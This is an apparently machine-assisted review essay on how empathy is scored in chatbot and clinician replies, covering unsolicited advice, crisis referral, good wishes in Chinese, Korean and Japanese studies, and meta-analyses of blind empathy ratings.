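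The people in this study had posted on forums that exist to give advice, while the characters in Lend an Ear were designed to want acknowledgement, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that a fixed penalty for advice suits some conversations but not others, and that scoring needs to account for what the person wanted.

### Therapists asked questions where chatbots made suggestions

Therapists object, more specifically, that chatbots advise before they know enough. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, wrote two sets of messages from fictional clients. One client was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots answered the same messages, and two researchers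 coded what each response did.

| Move | Therapists, average count | Chatbots, average count |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirming something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Sympathising | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The differences in questions and suggestions are the most reliable, because only they would remain significant after a strict correction for the eight comparisons the team reports. The difference in sympathy could easily be chance.

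Chatbots named the client's emotions as often as therapists did, so their advice hadn't displaced that kind of understanding, but they asked fewer questions. A therapist reading one chatbot's response to the first client pointed out that nobody knew whether he had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another warned that in some families a son can't argue with his father, so advice to reason with the parents would show the client that the chatbot hadn't understood his position. Advice of this kind displaces understanding because the chatbot gives it instead of asking the questions that would have made it useful.

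Length explains some of the difference in suggestions. The chatbots wrote an average of 1,415 words and the therapists 393, so the chatbots had more room for every move. Dividing the average number of suggestions by the average word count gives about 5 suggestions per thousand words for chatbots and nearly 8 for therapists. These rates are rough because a message with several suggestions may have counted only once. But length can't explain the difference in questions, since the chatbots asked fewer despite writing more than three times as much.

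The therapists accepted the content of some of the advice. One called a chatbot's suggestions great but would have turned them into questions, such as whether the client had considered telling his family what made his girlfriend a good match. Therapists prefer questions partly because they want clients to reach their own conclusions and use the same reasoning later. That goal makes sense over months of therapy but is less obviously right for a person who sends one message to a chatbot and may never return.

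Scholich and colleagues collected the chatbots' responses in May 2024, and newer models may behave differently. When Kumar and colleagues had models play the supporter in Lend an Ear, GPT-4o had a median advice score of 3 out of 5, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had a median of 1. A low score is good there because the characters wanted to be heard, but it doesn't show whether the newer models would give advice to someone who needed it.

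### Making a reply warmer without adding advice

Researchers can separate empathy from advice by keeping the advice fixed and changing everything around it. *From Generation to Collaboration* did roughly this with physicians' replies to 163 messages from men who had had prostate cancer surgery. The replies averaged 66 words. The team asked models to edit them to sound more empathetic while keeping their meaning.

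With a simple prompt, the models often added medical content. Two urologists reviewed the 163 edits by one model, Llama 3.1, and found problems in 32. In 13, the model had added a follow-up recommendation that the physician never made, and in 4 it had added other unnecessary advice. One edited reply included a tip about a more cushioned bicycle seat. The urologists worried that extra follow-up would make patients anxious and lead to needless appointments.

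Asking for more empathy made this worse. The team told a Gemini model to make replies "empathic", then "high empathic", then "extreme empathic". The "empathic" replies contained an average of 1.45 times as many medical facts as the physician's reply, and the "extreme empathic" replies contained 2.41 times as many. The share of medical facts that the physician's reply supported fell from 91% to 78%. The model seems to have treated extra information and recommendations as part of being caring, as some of the taxonomies do.

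The team then wrote a stricter prompt, telling the model to express empathy through tone and acknowledgement, keep the reply about the same length, and add no advice, follow-up recommendations or false reassurance. Two model judges still preferred the edited replies to the physicians' originals in more than 90% of pairs, whichever of four models had done the editing. A reply can therefore seem much more empathic without any new advice, at least to a model.

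In six of eight direct comparisons, the judges, all of them models, preferred the looser edits to the stricter ones made under the ban on advice. The missing advice may not be the reason, because the stricter prompt also limited length and reassurance. It is also unclear how many patients would agree with the models.

In this experiment, the physicians' replies already contained the advice that patients had requested, and the edits added acknowledgement around it. The experiment therefore comes closer to testing whether advice and acknowledgement work well together, and the result is encouraging. It doesn't show that empathy is better without advice.

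### The same reply with and without its advice

The reply to the sleepless patient shows how much the choice of scheme matters. The full version is "It makes sense that you feel worn out. You have kept going, and that counts. You could see a doctor this week. I hope you feel better soon." The shorter version leaves out the advice to see a doctor.

The Lend an Ear scores below are invented for illustration, and the reply is scored as if it were a whole conversation. It gets 4 for validation, 3 for understanding, and 1 each for encouraging elaboration, self-oriented responding and dismissing emotions. For advice, it gets 3 if the advice is included and 1 if it is left out.

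| Scheme | With the advice | Without the advice |
|---|---|---|
| D4's four categories | All four | Three, with no suggestion |
| Ten tactics | Five tactics, covering all three components of empathy | Four tactics, with no sign of motivational empathy |
| Lend an Ear total | (4 + 3 + 1) − (3 + 1 + 1) = 3 | (4 + 3 + 1) − (1 + 1 + 1) = 5 |

Deleting the sentence makes the reply less complete under D4's scheme. Under the ten tactics, it removes the only evidence that the writer wants to help. Under Lend an Ear, it improves the reply's score by two points. Readers might not notice the improvement, since the preference-test curve suggests they would choose the shorter version only about 55% of the time.

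Rewording the advice as a question would change its scores but not its purpose. "Have you been able to talk to a doctor about this?" still raises the idea of seeing a doctor. In the Lend an Ear taxonomy, asking whether someone has sought help counts as cognitive empathy, while encouraging them to talk to someone counts as misattuned advice. The question would probably get a lower advice score and a slightly higher elaboration score. It might also be better, because the patient may already have seen a doctor.

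Whether the original sentence is a fault depends on facts that none of the three schemes records. Advice is part of what the patient came for if she wrote to a clinic, but she may have wanted only the first two sentences if she wrote to a friend late at night. A doctor may be able to treat her month of bad sleep, but a recommendation to see one doesn't address her feeling that she is letting everyone down.

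### Referral after a disclosure of risk

Suppose the patient adds that she has been thinking about ending her life. A reply must now direct her to help, even if she didn't ask for it. The usual objections to unsolicited advice don't hold if she is in immediate danger, because they depend on her being able to ignore the advice safely and on delay doing little harm. A person in crisis may also be unable to work out whom to call or find the number, so she could go without help if left to reach her own conclusion. Someone who learns of the danger has a duty to act on it, whether or not she would rate the referral as empathic.

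The therapists interviewed by Scholich and colleagues said they avoid telling clients what to do in ordinary sessions but become direct when a client is at risk. They ask whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and they make sure help is on the way. The chatbots tended to do the reverse. They gave the first client plenty of firm advice about his family, then told the suicidal client not to hesitate to contact a hotline. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call, and two of those did so two messages after the client had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

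A score that subtracts points for unsolicited advice would reward the wrong reply here. A warm message that validated the patient's despair but mentioned no source of help could score higher than an equally warm one that told her to call a crisis line now. Kumar and colleagues didn't face this problem, because none of their five scenarios involved a risk of suicide. Their coach also didn't treat every referral as a mistake. Its instructions include a sample answer that praises a supporter who had asked about seeing a therapist and added that it was fine to reach out for help. The problem arises when other researchers apply the same six scores to consultations about depression.

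The ban on new recommendations in *From Generation to Collaboration* needs a similar exception. The ban prevents a model from inventing follow-up appointments, but it would also stop the model from adding a crisis number if a physician had overlooked a patient's mention of suicide. An editing system could instead alert the physician before anyone sends the reply.

Researchers who score such conversations should record referral separately from advice. When someone discloses a serious risk, the coder would first check whether the reply directs them to suitable help, and fail any reply that doesn't, however validating it is. The coder could also judge how well the reply makes the referral. For example, "Call this number now, and tell me when you've got through" is better than a hotline number at the bottom of a long list of relaxation tips.

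## What does a wish or blessing do, and do the categories hold across languages?

Coders can put a good wish such as "I hope you feel better soon" in the same category as riskier sentences, even though it looks like the safest sentence in the reply to the sleepless patient. Unlike advice, it gives her nothing to do. Customs around good wishes also vary with the language and the setting.

### A wish, a prediction and a religious blessing

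Speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, sorts utterances by what a speaker does in making them. A prediction commits the speaker to something being true, whereas a wish expresses an attitude towards something that may or may not happen. If a patient is no better in a month, "You will get well soon" was wrong, but "I hope you get well soon" was not, though it may have been insincere.

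| Sentence | What the speaker does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope you get well soon" | Expresses a hope | The speaker doesn't mean it |
| "You will get well soon" | Says what will happen | The patient doesn't recover, or the speaker had no grounds for saying so |
| "God bless you" | Calls on God to help the patient | The patient doesn't share the belief, or the speaker doesn't |

"I'm praying for you" is a harder case because it also reports what the speaker is doing, and if a model sent it, that report would almost certainly be false. Whether a model that writes "I hope" feels any hope is part of the open question about felt empathy. A prediction is easier to assess because anyone can compare it with what happens to the patient.

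D4's blessing category mixes wishes ("Hope you get well soon!") with predictions ("you will get well soon"). The prediction was probably in the original Chinese. Yao and colleagues list *huì hǎo qǐlái*, which they translate as "will get better", among the typical words for empathy, and *huì* marks something the speaker expects. A Chinese wish would normally start with a word for "wish" or "hope". None of their published examples is religious.

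The ten-tactic codebook separates some predictions by what they are about. "Everything will be okay" counts as reappraisal, but Gueorguieva and colleagues class "You are going to get through this" as empowerment because it refers to the person's strength. The difference matters to someone with a lasting illness, who may well get through a bad month even if everything is not okay.

### When reassurance is false

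False reassurance is telling a patient that all is well, or soon will be, without good grounds. It is dangerous partly because it does bring relief. A patient who believes her sleeplessness will pass may put off seeing a doctor, and if it doesn't pass, she may trust the next reassurance less. An early "you'll be fine" can also end the conversation before she mentions what frightens her most.

Reassurance is common in medicine because it works, at least in the short term. Jiang, Mao and Wang, in *It's nothing serious, take it easy*, studied how doctors calm patients on Dingxiang Yisheng, a large Chinese consultation website. The doctors relied heavily on friendly talk and on the diagnosis itself. In their comments, patients described relief and credited it to the doctors' expertise, attitude, speed and communication skills. These comments can't show whether the reassurance was correct, because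 a wrongly reassured patient would probably feel the same relief at first.

In a borderline case from D4, the acting doctor called the final-year student's condition "not very serious", though his recorded diagnosis is moderate depression. The answer is defensible because moderate is below severe and the doctor also referred him to a hospital. But a student who remembers only the reassurance might not go.

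A doctor can base "it's nothing serious" on a diagnosis, but a model that has read two sentences about bad sleep has much less basis for predicting recovery. A wish for recovery avoids most of this problem, although it still implies that recovery is possible. "Hope you get well soon" isn't false when said to someone with terminal cancer, but it suggests that the writer hasn't taken in the news. "I hope this week is a little easier" would suit both that person and someone who is sleeping badly.

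### Good wishes in Chinese consultations

Doctors on Chinese consultation apps offer good wishes, though less often than one might expect from D4's list. Zhang (2024), in *COVID-19 online medical consultation in China*, analysed 120 text consultations from 2020, 60 from each of two apps. Doctors gave a blessing, such as "Wishing you a speedy recovery", in 23 (19.2%) and comforted or empathised with the patient in 47.5%. Only one patient gave the doctor a blessing, while 53 said thank you.

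Zhang codes blessings separately from comfort and empathy, and describes them as a sign that a consultation is closing. But by Zhang's count, the blessing came in the middle stage in 14 of the 23 consultations and near the end in only 9. This may be because a doctor who answers by text can't be sure that the patient will write again, so any message could be the last. The counts come from one coder, who was highly consistent when coding the texts again a year later, but a second coder might have disagreed.

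Doctors also close consultations in other ways. Yang and Cheng (2024), in *Closing medical encounters in China's Mainland*, examined 75 encounters and describe doctors indirectly prompting the patient to begin the final exchange. A good wish is an accepted part of a Chinese consultation, but it came near the end of only 9 of Zhang's 120 consultations, so there is little reason to treat it as the standard ending.

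Doctors may also have commercial reasons to be gracious. Patients on the apps rate their doctors, and in 16 of the consultations the doctor promoted their own services, for instance by asking for positive comments. Zhang suggests that greetings and blessings help doctors appear friendly and earn good ratings. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare ratings between doctors who offered blessings and those who didn't.

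There is hardly any direct evidence on whether readers find a good wish warm, formulaic or out of place, and researchers have sometimes decided this themselves. In their coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues placed a theme described as explicit mention of prayer among the "misattuned" themes for personal troubles, where it accounts for about 3%, and grouped it with advice. "Have you tried praying?" is advice, but the theme could also include "I'm praying for you", which some grieving people would find deeply kind and others presumptuous. The people in trouble were simulated, so nobody could report how it felt to receive either sentence.

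### Korean speakers preferred shorter replies than models did

Tests in Korean and Japanese examine how intense and how optimistic a reply should be. These qualities are related to good wishes, but the tests don't isolate the wishes themselves.

In 2025, researchers in South Korea gave 40 native speakers and 13 models the same 12 multiple-choice questions. Each question described a relationship and a situation, quoted what one person said, and asked for the best reply. Six questions involved a parent and child or friends of the same age, and the other six involved distant acquaintances, moderately close friends or very close friends. Half the situations were happy and half were unhappy.

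The choices were a human reply averaging 14 words, a shortened version of it (9 words), an expanded version (25 words) and a reply by a model (43 words). Participants could also write their own. Each model answered the full set 40 times, to match the number of people.

People tended to prefer longer replies between parent and child, especially when the parent was giving support, and shorter replies between friends. The closer the friends, the shorter the preferred reply. Most models chose the long, model-written reply more often than people did, and their choices varied less from question to question. Their choices matched people's least well when the friends were only moderately close.

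Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human choices, with a rank correlation of 0.52, while GPT-4o reached only 0.12. Extra training in Korean didn't help much. Among Korean-trained versions of four open models, three had a lower correlation than the original and one had a slightly higher one. Size didn't help either, since the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 scored 0.09 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.19. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how a chatbot would do in Korean today.

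The researchers conclude that models over-empathise. The participants' comments support this, because many called the models' replies unnatural, robotic or overdone. They said good empathy depends on *nunchi*, the skill of reading another person's feelings and social position from small cues. But the multiple-choice results are less clear, since the most intense reply was also the longest and the only one a model had written. A model that tended to pick long replies, or replies resembling its own, would have made the same choices.

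The replies also differed in what they did. In one question, a distant acquaintance complains that six months at an English academy have taught them nothing. The two shortest replies encourage the acquaintance to keep going and predict that their English will improve soon, while the two longest suggest trying a different academy. Anyone who preferred a short reply therefore had to accept a prediction with no evidence behind it. The original of that prediction came from a Korean speaker, so unfounded optimism isn't unique to models.

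The researchers also did not ask the same questions in English. English speakers might find the models' replies overdone too, in which case the result would be about models in general rather than about Korean.

### Japanese raters and optimistic replies

*EmplifAI* contains 4,125 short Japanese dialogues about living with a chronic illness. Crowd workers drew on their own medical experiences to write 280 situations, ten for each of 28 emotion labels, such as grief, relief, embarrassment and pride. Other workers then wrote dialogues between a patient and a supporter for each situation. The labels describe only the patient's feelings, not the supporter's replies, so the dataset can't show how often supporters offered a wish or a prediction.

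To compare its Gemini judge with crowd workers, the team had four models write dialogues for 100 of these situations. The judge and three crowd workers scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table gives the average scores for two of these qualities. "Sense of security" is how much the reply would calm the patient and make them feel safe.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | General empathy: judge | General empathy: people | Sense of security: judge | Sense of security: people |
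|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (o3-pro) | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek (distilled, 32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp (trained on the dataset) | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| Swallow (trained on the dataset) | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 2.82 |

The judge put GPT well ahead of DeepSeek on both qualities, while people rated them about equally. The judge also exaggerated the differences between models, with average scores for general empathy that spanned 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for people. For individual DeepSeek dialogues, the correlation between judge and people on general empathy was 0.72. It couldn't be calculated for GPT because the judge gave every dialogue a 5. GPT's scores varied slightly on how well the reply matched the patient's particular emotion, but the correlation there was only 0.16.

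To find out why, the team read the dialogues on which the judge and the people differed most. GPT's replies were polite and constructive but turned to the future too quickly. In one, the supporter pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. The team concluded that the human raters wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress before trying to improve anything, and that cheerful suggestions could add to the pressure on someone who is already struggling.

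"You will get well soon" is also about the future, so the finding is a reason for caution about predictions. The evidence is indirect, though, because the explanation comes from the researchers' reading of selected dialogues, and they didn't test a reply with and without its optimistic sentence. They also had no English-speaking raters, who might have made the same complaint.

### One rating scale in two languages

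*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares ratings of whole systems between languages, using 200 people in mainland China and 200 who had answered in English, most of them living in Europe. Each person watched one of four videos, two of an empathic assistant and two of an ordinary app, then rated ten statements such as "The system understood my needs" on sliders from 0 to 100.

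To translate "The system sympathized with me" into Chinese, the translators had to decide what empathy is. They considered *tóngqíng*, which often implies pity, but chose *gòngqíng*, which is closer to shared understanding. Researchers using one coding scheme in both languages would have to make similar choices for each category.

The translated scale passed the standard statistical tests of whether each statement relates to the underlying quality in the same way in both languages. The two groups also rated the empathic assistants alike. But the Chinese participants rated the ordinary apps much higher than the English group did, with medians up to 52 points higher on the part of the scale about emotional responsiveness. Their ratings on that part were also more closely correlated with their ratings on the part about understanding and trust (0.94 in Chinese, 0.85 in English).

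Culture is one possible explanation for the higher ratings. Schmidmaier and colleagues also cite research in which Chinese respondents avoided the bottom of rating scales, and they recruited the two groups through different companies. Whatever the cause, a study that measured an empathic chatbot's benefit as the difference between its rating and an ordinary chatbot's would find a smaller benefit in China, even if both groups liked the empathic chatbot equally.

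The scale doesn't record individual moves, so it can't show whether a blessing or a piece of advice counts for more in one language than in another. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that Chinese people tend to prefer practical advice to direct emotional validation. If that holds for conversations with chatbots, counting suggestions as empathy, as D4 does, may suit Chinese patients better than deducting points for them.

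### Counting good wishes across languages

No published study seems to have counted good wishes in several languages with one codebook, and the separate counts can't be compared directly. Zhang's 19.2% is a share of Chinese consultations. Welivita and Pu's 4.41% for wishing is a share of sentences in American small talk, and it excludes hopes for someone in trouble.

The unit of counting matters even more than the definitions. A D4 consultation has about 30 utterances by the doctor. If every doctor ended with one blessing, blessings would appear in 100% of consultations but make up about 3% of doctors' utterances.

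Coders would also need to recognise forms that don't translate directly. For example, Jin and Tay (2025) study reassurance in Chinese online consultations that use *hao-bu-hao* (literally "right-not-right"). A coder working from a list of phrases translated from English could easily miss this form. Chinese doctors may well offer more good wishes than English-speaking ones, but we can't conclude that from these figures.

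## Do readers find models' replies more empathic than clinicians' replies?

In most blind comparisons of written replies, readers find the model's reply more empathic than the clinician's. The gap varies widely, and in a few studies readers rate the clinicians' replies higher. The results depend largely on who the clinicians were, how much time they had, and who rated the replies.

### The 2023 forum study

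The best-known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The team took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers, and gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each pair of replies without knowing who had written which. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies. They also preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

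ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' replies 52, and the physicians were volunteers answering strangers. The result shows that a 2023 chatbot's replies seemed kinder than doctors' quick answers on Reddit, but not how those doctors would have written to their own patients.

### Three pooled estimates

Howcroft and colleagues searched for comparisons of this kind up to November 2024 and found 15. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot had a statistically significant advantage. They pooled a slightly different set of 13, which included a dermatology study that favoured physicians and left out a cancer study that favoured chatbots. The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means a chatbot's reply would seem more empathic than a practitioner's about 73% of the time.

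Results varied widely around the average. Effects in single studies ranged from −0.99, in favour of dermatologists, to 2.08, in favour of a model answering patients' complaints. The reviewers estimate that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread of true effects across the nine GPT-4 studies suggests that a new GPT-4 study in another clinic could plausibly find anything from no difference to an effect of about 2.1.

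A broader review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), compares models with human writers in general. Gueorguieva and colleagues, who share an author with the review, cite its pooled estimate as 0.54 over 19 effects. At that size, the model's reply would be the more empathic one about 65% of the time. All 19 effects favoured the model, so they can't include the negative effect from the dermatology study.

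The largest estimate is the least reliable. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies, none of them a randomised trial, and pooled four to get 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). But the paper lists the four inconsistently, with the Ayers study in one list and a study of bowel disease that found almost no difference in its place in another. The other three studies are also in Howcroft and colleagues' pool, where their effects average 0.80. Adding the bowel disease study should lower a simple average to about 0.60, well below 1.02. The paper also gives the Ayers result as an odds ratio of about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio is about 17.

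The three reviews therefore overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. The direction of the effect is well supported for short written replies, and 0.5 to 0.9 is a reasonable range for its average size.

### What the chatbot's replies did differently

Ratings alone can't explain why readers preferred the chatbot. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) randomly selected 65 of the original 195 questions and had people rate and code both the chatbot's and the clinician's replies. The 1,454 raters were American adults recruited online. Each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

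Lay readers gave the chatbot's replies an average rating of 3.25 and the physicians' replies 2.60. Ruben and colleagues report this as a d of 0.56, but they divided the gap by the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation, as reviewers usually do, gives about 0.83. The health professionals in the original study saw a much bigger difference than the lay readers did. Howcroft and colleagues calculated a d of 1.91 from the professionals' ratings.

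Eleven trained undergraduates scored 13 features of each reply from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). They didn't know that any reply came from a chatbot. The table shows nine of these features, with d calculated for paired data.

| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
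| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, which isn't an expression of empathy. The difference in validation was much smaller than the difference in listening, and the difference in reassurance was smaller still. The chatbot also gave more medical information, so its warmth didn't replace content.

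The coders were told to consider both how often a feature appeared and how strong it was, which favours long replies. A 211-word reply has room to mention the patient's symptoms, normalise the worry and recommend a follow-up, while a 52-word reply may have room for only one of these. The coding therefore describes what readers saw, but it can't show whether a reply scored higher because its style was kinder or because it was longer.

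Such scores can fail to reflect how directly a reply addresses a patient's fear, as one published pair of replies shows. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta was terrified after reading that untreated people live to 35 on average. The chatbot called the anxiety understandable, explained the condition and said that the outlook depended on many factors. The physician explained that the average came from people who never get treatment, said the chances were good, and promised that the patient would not suddenly drop dead. The chatbot's reply validates the patient's anxiety more clearly, but the physician's reply deals more directly with what the patient was afraid of.

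### Dermatology, bowel disease and cancer

The two dermatology studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review favoured the clinicians. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as clearly more empathic than those of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Lay raters also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other, coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chat transcripts. The clinicians used more of them in total, although Google's Med-PaLM 2 used more expressions of compassion. The researchers pointed out that nobody had asked Med-PaLM 2 to be empathic, but this was also true of the other chatbots.

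Whether clinicians know the patient may matter more than their specialty. Clinicians wrote to their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. One was the dermatology study with the effect of −0.99. The other used messages to an internal medicine practice and found an effect of 0.48 in the model's favour, well below the average. Two studies are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the gap may be smaller when the clinician knows the patient.

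In the bowel disease study in Richter and colleagues' review, empathy ratings averaged 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for gastroenterologists. ChatGPT did worse than the doctors on excerpts from longer consultations. The researchers suggest that it may have missed emotional cues that built up over several turns.

The most striking disagreement comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. They collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese oncologists and people with cancer, and had GPT-4 answer the patients' messages. Both sets of replies were then rated by three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients who were in treatment but hadn't written the messages.

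The researchers split the consultations into patient education, such as explaining a scan, and medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment. The table shows how many replies the raters placed in the top two of five empathy levels.

| Raters and type of consultation | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists, education | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| Oncologists, decisions | 30.2% | 47.2% |
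| Patients, education | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| Patients, decisions | 70.3% | 16.9% |

On education, the patients rated the physicians' replies only slightly higher than GPT-4's. Both had a median of 4 out of 5, and the averages, calculated from the published counts, are 3.70 for the physicians and 3.64 for GPT-4. On decisions, the physicians' median was 4 and GPT-4's was 2. An oncologist reading GPT-4's answers about scans and symptoms would have concluded that the model was far more empathic than the physicians, but the patients saw almost no difference.

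Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long replies looked thorough to doctors but made it hard for patients to find the important part. The physicians also knew the history of their existing patients, who often left it out of their messages, and GPT-4 couldn't ask for it. If someone who has had chemotherapy mentions nausea, advice about diet may show that the writer doesn't know their history. Trust probably mattered too, since patients may have been reluctant to call a reply caring if they didn't trust it. They found 93% of the physicians' replies about decisions at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's.

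All the patients' ratings came from 20 people, which makes the sample weaker than it looks. If a few of them strongly disliked GPT-4's style, they could have shifted hundreds of ratings, and the statistical tests treat the consultations as independent. Even so, the gap on decisions is too wide for a few unusual raters to explain easily.

### Do models win because they write more?

There is some evidence that models score higher because their replies are longer. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025), 30 people rated replies to nine scenarios. ChatGPT and Claude each averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, health professionals averaged 2.6, and longer replies typically scored higher. In a breast reconstruction study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians' replies, but its brief ones did not.

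Length can't be the whole explanation. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the human writers' replies averaged 234 words, as did GPT-4 Turbo's, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 and Qwen 2.5's averaged 166. Readers still rated all three models higher, with standardised mean differences of 0.37 to 0.45, about half of Howcroft and colleagues' pooled figure. The comparison is rough because the writers and settings differed, but it is consistent with length accounting for some of the advantage in medical studies and wording for the rest. Part of the effect of wording may come from a recurring template that readers like.

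Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers a related explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). A model trained on billions of words from people comforting one another produces something like their average, which removes individual lapses such as a clumsy joke or an impatient remark. This would explain why models beat the typical human writer without any special insight. It also implies that the best human replies could still be better than the models'.

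Longer replies can also be harder to use. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) compared answers to 100 questions from a website where patients pay to consult a doctor. The doctors averaged 194 words, GPT-4o 477 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 889. The doctors wrote at roughly a ninth-grade reading level and Gemini at an eleventh-grade level, while American health bodies recommend sixth to eighth grade. Two coders labelled the emotion in each sentence, and neutral information was the largest category in nearly every reply by doctors and chatbots. Nobody rated the replies for empathy, so the study can't show which ones patients would have found more caring.

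### Do clinicians lose because they are short of time?

The same study suggests that working conditions affect replies, since its paid doctors wrote nearly four times as much as the volunteers on Reddit. Muthukumar's health professionals, who earned a modest fee for an online survey, took 8 to 15 minutes to write all nine replies, or less than two minutes each. These studies therefore partly measure how hard people try when they have little incentive to do more.

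Comparing models' replies with clinicians' hurried replies is fair if a hospital is deciding whether a model should draft its messages, because a patient who writes to a busy clinic will get a hurried reply. But it isn't a fair test of how much empathy clinicians are able to express. To test that, researchers would need to give clinicians paid time, the patient's history and a clear instruction to be supportive. No comparison in Howcroft and colleagues' review provided all three.

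An empathy score leaves out a lot, even as a guide to what a hospital should do. Richter and colleagues reviewed a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT's replies scored higher for empathy, but evaluators preferred the physicians' replies overall, by 46.9% to 34.9%, and found them more useful. In a German study, physicians flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but the patients rated those answers as highly as the others.

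### Stand-in patients, written text and older models

All the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies were observers. Ruben and colleagues defend using observers in place of patients, citing research in which people who imagined being the patient gave ratings similar to those of real patients. But the cancer study shows that raters' backgrounds matter, and in earlier evidence on the reliability of ratings, experts and recipients often disagreed.

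Other groups of patients have rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic. In the German study, 64 patients rated answers to general health questions for empathy, giving ChatGPT's an average of 4.18 out of 5 and physicians' 2.70. In an Italian study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT's replies only 1.38 points higher than neurologists' on an empathy scale from 10 to 50, a standardised mean difference of 0.15. That study was the only one of the 15 to use a validated empathy questionnaire, and its effect was the smallest of those that favoured a model. However, it used only four patient questions, so the small gap may reflect those questions more than the questionnaire.

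Outside medicine, some researchers have asked recipients to rate the replies. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation of their own, then gave them a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Recipients felt more heard and better understood when the reply came from Bing Chat. This suggests that recipients, and not only outside raters, can prefer a chatbot's replies, although the human writers in this study were not the recipients' doctors.

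In all 15 medical studies, raters judged empathy from written text. A clinician in the room can nod, lean forward or wait while a patient cries, and none of this appears in a transcript. The findings are still relevant to patient messaging, since clinicians now do a lot of their work in writing, but they can't be assumed to hold for consultations in person or by phone. Howcroft and colleagues found no comparison that used a voice model.

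Finally, the chatbots in these studies are several generations old. The pooled effect was 0.51 for GPT-3.5 and 1.03 for GPT-4, which suggests that newer models do better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the trend is real, the reviews underestimate the effect for current models. But newer models may also write in a different style, and developers may have changed how readily the models validate feelings or give advice, so extrapolating from the old figures isn't reliable.

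### What happens when readers know who wrote the reply

In nearly all the medical comparisons, readers weren't told who wrote each reply. Ruben and colleagues varied both the actual author and the author named to readers. The table shows the average empathy ratings.

| | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 |

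Readers rated the same text lower when they thought a chatbot had written it, by 0.35 points for the chatbot's replies and 0.25 for the physicians'. The actual author made about three times as much difference as the label. The chatbot led by about 1.02 points when both replies had the same label, and by 0.72 points, roughly 30% less, when the labels were accurate.

The size of the label effect is less certain than it looks in the table. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who couldn't correctly name the supposed author, and the two "chatbot" groups were then half the size of the "physician" groups. If many people were excluded because they didn't believe the label, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

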